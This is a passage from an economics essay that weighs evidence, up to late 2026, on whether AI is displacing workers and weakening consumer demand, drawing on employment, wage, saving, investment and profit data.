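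The method has also changed. Earlier versions emphasised an estimate that adjusted for changes at each firm (13% in the data up to July 2025), while the new version emphasises the simpler comparison in the table. Estimates that adjust for firms still point in the same direction, but they now depend more on how they are calculated. The 19% figure therefore describes what happened at these firms well, but it doesn't reliably show how much of it AI caused.

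The gap is also too small to test whether lower spending by displaced workers leaves firms short of customers. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 would normally earn 5% of all wages, with two fifths of that coming from the more exposed jobs. If employment in those jobs were 19% lower and none of the displaced workers found other work, the age group would lose about 0.4% of all wages. If they cut their spending by 65 cents for each dollar lost, consumer spending would fall by about 0.2%.

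Other studies have found even smaller effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three from 2025 that also found no widespread fall in jobs exposed to AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records. They ruled out average effects of more than 1% on earnings or hours.

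These findings are compatible with the Stanford study, because losses among people in their early twenties barely change the average for a whole occupation. The Danish data are also from 2024 and earlier, when most people used AI as a chatbot. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish a day's software work without help, so a new study of the same occupations might find larger effects.

### Call centres

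Call centres are a better place to look for displacement among workers of all ages, since chatbots can answer many of the same questions. But the industry does not seem to be shrinking overseas. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes overseas call centre employment as still growing very fast. According to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, the number of workers in the Philippine industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. The article attributes the growth to AI making the service cheaper, so that companies buy more of it. That would put call centres at the early stage of Bessen's pattern, where cotton cloth was in the nineteenth century.

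Some of that growth may be jobs moved from other countries. Major American companies have cut thousands of support jobs at home, and moving a job to Manila raises employment in the Philippines but not worldwide. Most of those nine years were also before ChatGPT's release. The figures therefore can't show whether AI has reduced call centre work overall, but chatbots have clearly not replaced most of these workers.

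### What employers say about layoffs

Investors may take job cuts attributed to AI as a sign that a company is becoming more efficient, but they may sell its shares if it blames weak sales or overhiring. Some companies therefore have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, while others may avoid mentioning it for fear of angering staff and customers.

Block, the payments company whose chief executive linked its layoffs to AI, had grown from fewer than 4,000 staff at the end of 2019 to about 10,000, so it might have needed to shrink even without AI.

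Layoffs attributed to AI can also have different causes. AI may already do the work, managers may expect that it soon will, or the company may need the money to buy computing power. Workers lose their pay in all three cases, but AI has replaced them only in the first.

Layoff announcements also leave out people whom companies never hired. If the Stanford study is right that AI has mainly reduced hiring, most of its effect on jobs won't appear in them. A count of layoffs that employers blame on AI could therefore be too high or too low, and it's hard to tell which.

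### Wages and the labour share

The labour share fell by 0.9 percentage points over the past year. By the earlier estimates, that fall would reduce consumer spending by 0.15% to 0.6% if output stayed the same. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) reports that consumer spending grew by 2.5% over the same year, so even the larger effect would be hard to notice.

Firms' labour costs are growing more slowly than their prices. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, while labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%, according to the first official estimates in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing, productivity rose only 0.3% and labour costs per unit rose 2.7%, so the gains came from other industries. This would fit AI raising productivity in offices, but output per hour often jumps for a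 quarter or two when sales grow faster than hiring.

Real wages fell by one measure and rose by another. Average hourly pay rose by 3.0% in the year to November and prices rose by about 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought roughly 0.7% less. But hourly compensation rose by 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter. That measure also includes benefits, bonuses and gains from share options, and better-paid workers receive most of the bonuses and options. Many workers may therefore be getting poorer even though average compensation is rising.

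TD Bank's *U.S. Consumer Spending Cools in September as Inflation Bites* (2026) attributes households' reduced purchasing power to high energy prices, so AI is not the obvious reason for falling real pay.

### Spending and saving

Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% after inflation in both the second and third quarters, according to TD Bank. But *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, shows that real spending rose by only 0.1% in September and not at all in October. Real income after tax fell by 0.2% in September but rose by 0.5% in October, so the October pause in spending did not come from falling income.

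Households saved 4.1% of their after-tax income in October. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the low US saving rate in *The AI Layoff Trap*. A low rate means that households are spending nearly everything they receive, which is not in itself a sign of weak demand. In the first worked example, the shift from wages to profits instead raised the saving rate from 20% to 25%, because owners still saved 20 while total income fell from 100 to 80.

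A low saving rate could mean that shareholders are spending more because they feel richer, or that workers are using their savings to pay for fuel and groceries. The national average doesn't show which. The household saving rate also excludes profits that companies keep instead of paying to shareholders, so owners could be saving more through their companies even as the rate falls.

The low saving rate is better evidence of a risk to consumer spending. Households with small savings have to cut their spending soon after they lose income, which supports the second claim in the chain. Other households may save more if they worry about their jobs. Personal saving was running at about $1 trillion a year in October. If the saving rate rose from 4.1% to 6%, households would spend around $460 billion a year less, or about 2% of consumer spending. This is about the same as the earlier estimate for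 a three-point fall in the labour share.

### Investment after subtracting imports

Investment in AI could replace lost consumer spending, but much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 million on servers, $90 million of it on imports, investment rises by $100 million but US gross domestic product (GDP) rises by only $10 million, because the rest was produced abroad.

In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers, parts and semiconductors took away. His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs more people in the United States. Rainey links AI investment to a gain of 13,000 manufacturing jobs in November, and construction firms added another 8,000.

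In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to President Obama, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom. He finds that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the boom has raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. He leaves out any gain in productivity. If he is right, unemployment would be about 4.3% without the boom, so AI investment is not hiding a large shortage of jobs.

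Imports also limit how far investment can make up for lost customers. In the first worked example, owners had 5 left over after consuming, and firms had no use for it. Buying imported servers would use that money, but most of the new sales would go to foreign suppliers. US firms that have lost customers would benefit only if those suppliers, or the people they pay, then bought American goods.

The wider economy was nevertheless growing quickly. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports that spending by American households and businesses on consumption and fixed investment, including imported goods, grew by 5.8%. It cites forecasts that growth in both measures will slow to around 2.9% in the fourth quarter.

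### Profits and AI suppliers

BEA estimated that corporate profits also rose, by $400.9 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first. BEA later revised second-quarter economic growth from 1.5% to 2.2%, so the profit figure may have changed too.

Rising total profits are compatible with Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. It predicts that firms in competitive industries will earn less than they could have if they had automated less, but they may still earn more than before. Total profits also include those of chipmakers and energy companies, which could be doing well while shops and restaurants lose customers. Employers in leisure and hospitality cut 31,000 jobs in November, and retailers cut 6,000. But these figures cover a single month, and higher fuel costs could also have contributed by leaving households less to spend at restaurants.

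The effect on demand also depends on what AI suppliers do with the money that their customers used to pay in wages, a factor mostly missing from Citrini's memo. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest US technology firms were spending more on capital investment than they earned from operations, so they were not accumulating unspent profits. Their own suppliers may save more of what they receive, but money that moves from office workers' salaries to AI companies isn't simply lost to the economy.

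Firms that spend more than they earn depend on lenders and investors. If AI revenue grows more slowly than those backers expect, the firms may have to cut investment, and their suppliers would then lose orders. Revenue could fall short because consumer demand is weak, but also because rivals charge less or customers find AI less useful than they expected.

### Which account do the data resemble?

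The main accounts of automation and demand predict different combinations of profits, consumption, interest rates and investment.

| Account | What it predicts | US data in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing firms automate too much | Mass layoffs, and lower profits in competitive industries than if firms had automated less | Few layoffs and rising total profits |
| Lost wages cause a slump | Weak consumption and falling interest rates | Consumption up 2.5% in a year, and economists expect a rate rise |
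| Owners' income finances an AI boom | Strong investment and a falling labour share | Both |

The data most resemble the third account. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that inflation is well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target and that economists still expected the Fed to raise interest rates after the November jobs report. If savers had far more money to lend than borrowers wanted, that should push interest rates down. Furman finds that the AI boom has pushed them up instead.

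The match is still weaker evidence than it seems, because an ordinary investment boom with high energy prices could produce similar figures even if AI had displaced nobody. AI explains much of the investment, but the labour share has been falling for decades, and its latest fall looks like those in earlier business cycles.

A boom now also doesn't rule out a slump later. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the investment boom comes first, and workers' weak spending matters only once the boom slows. The boom Caballero describes, in which share prices are high, can end in a crash or in a permanently larger capital stock. The United States in 2026 could be at the start of any of these paths.

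No one can yet measure whether weak sales make firms automate faster or slower, because sales have not been weak. Chen's β, the strength of that response, could be measured only in a downturn that hit some industries or regions harder than others. It would support the idea of a spiral if businesses in the harder-hit industries or regions replaced more of their staff with AI than similar businesses elsewhere, and the idea of a brake if they postponed their AI projects.

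The first account is easier to test now. Researchers could compare profits in industries that have cut many jobs with profits in the industries where the displaced workers used to spend. They would have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of energy prices and interest rates, which is difficult while displacement is this small. A more obvious warning would be the Stanford gap spreading to experienced workers, who earn more and have families and mortgages to pay for.

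Many economists think governments should not wait for such evidence. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement saying that institutions "must act now", according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and that this could displace many workers or greatly raise living standards. Some executives at AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also signed. The statement is an expert opinion about what AI may do over the next ten years, and someone could sign it without believing that large-scale displacement has begun.
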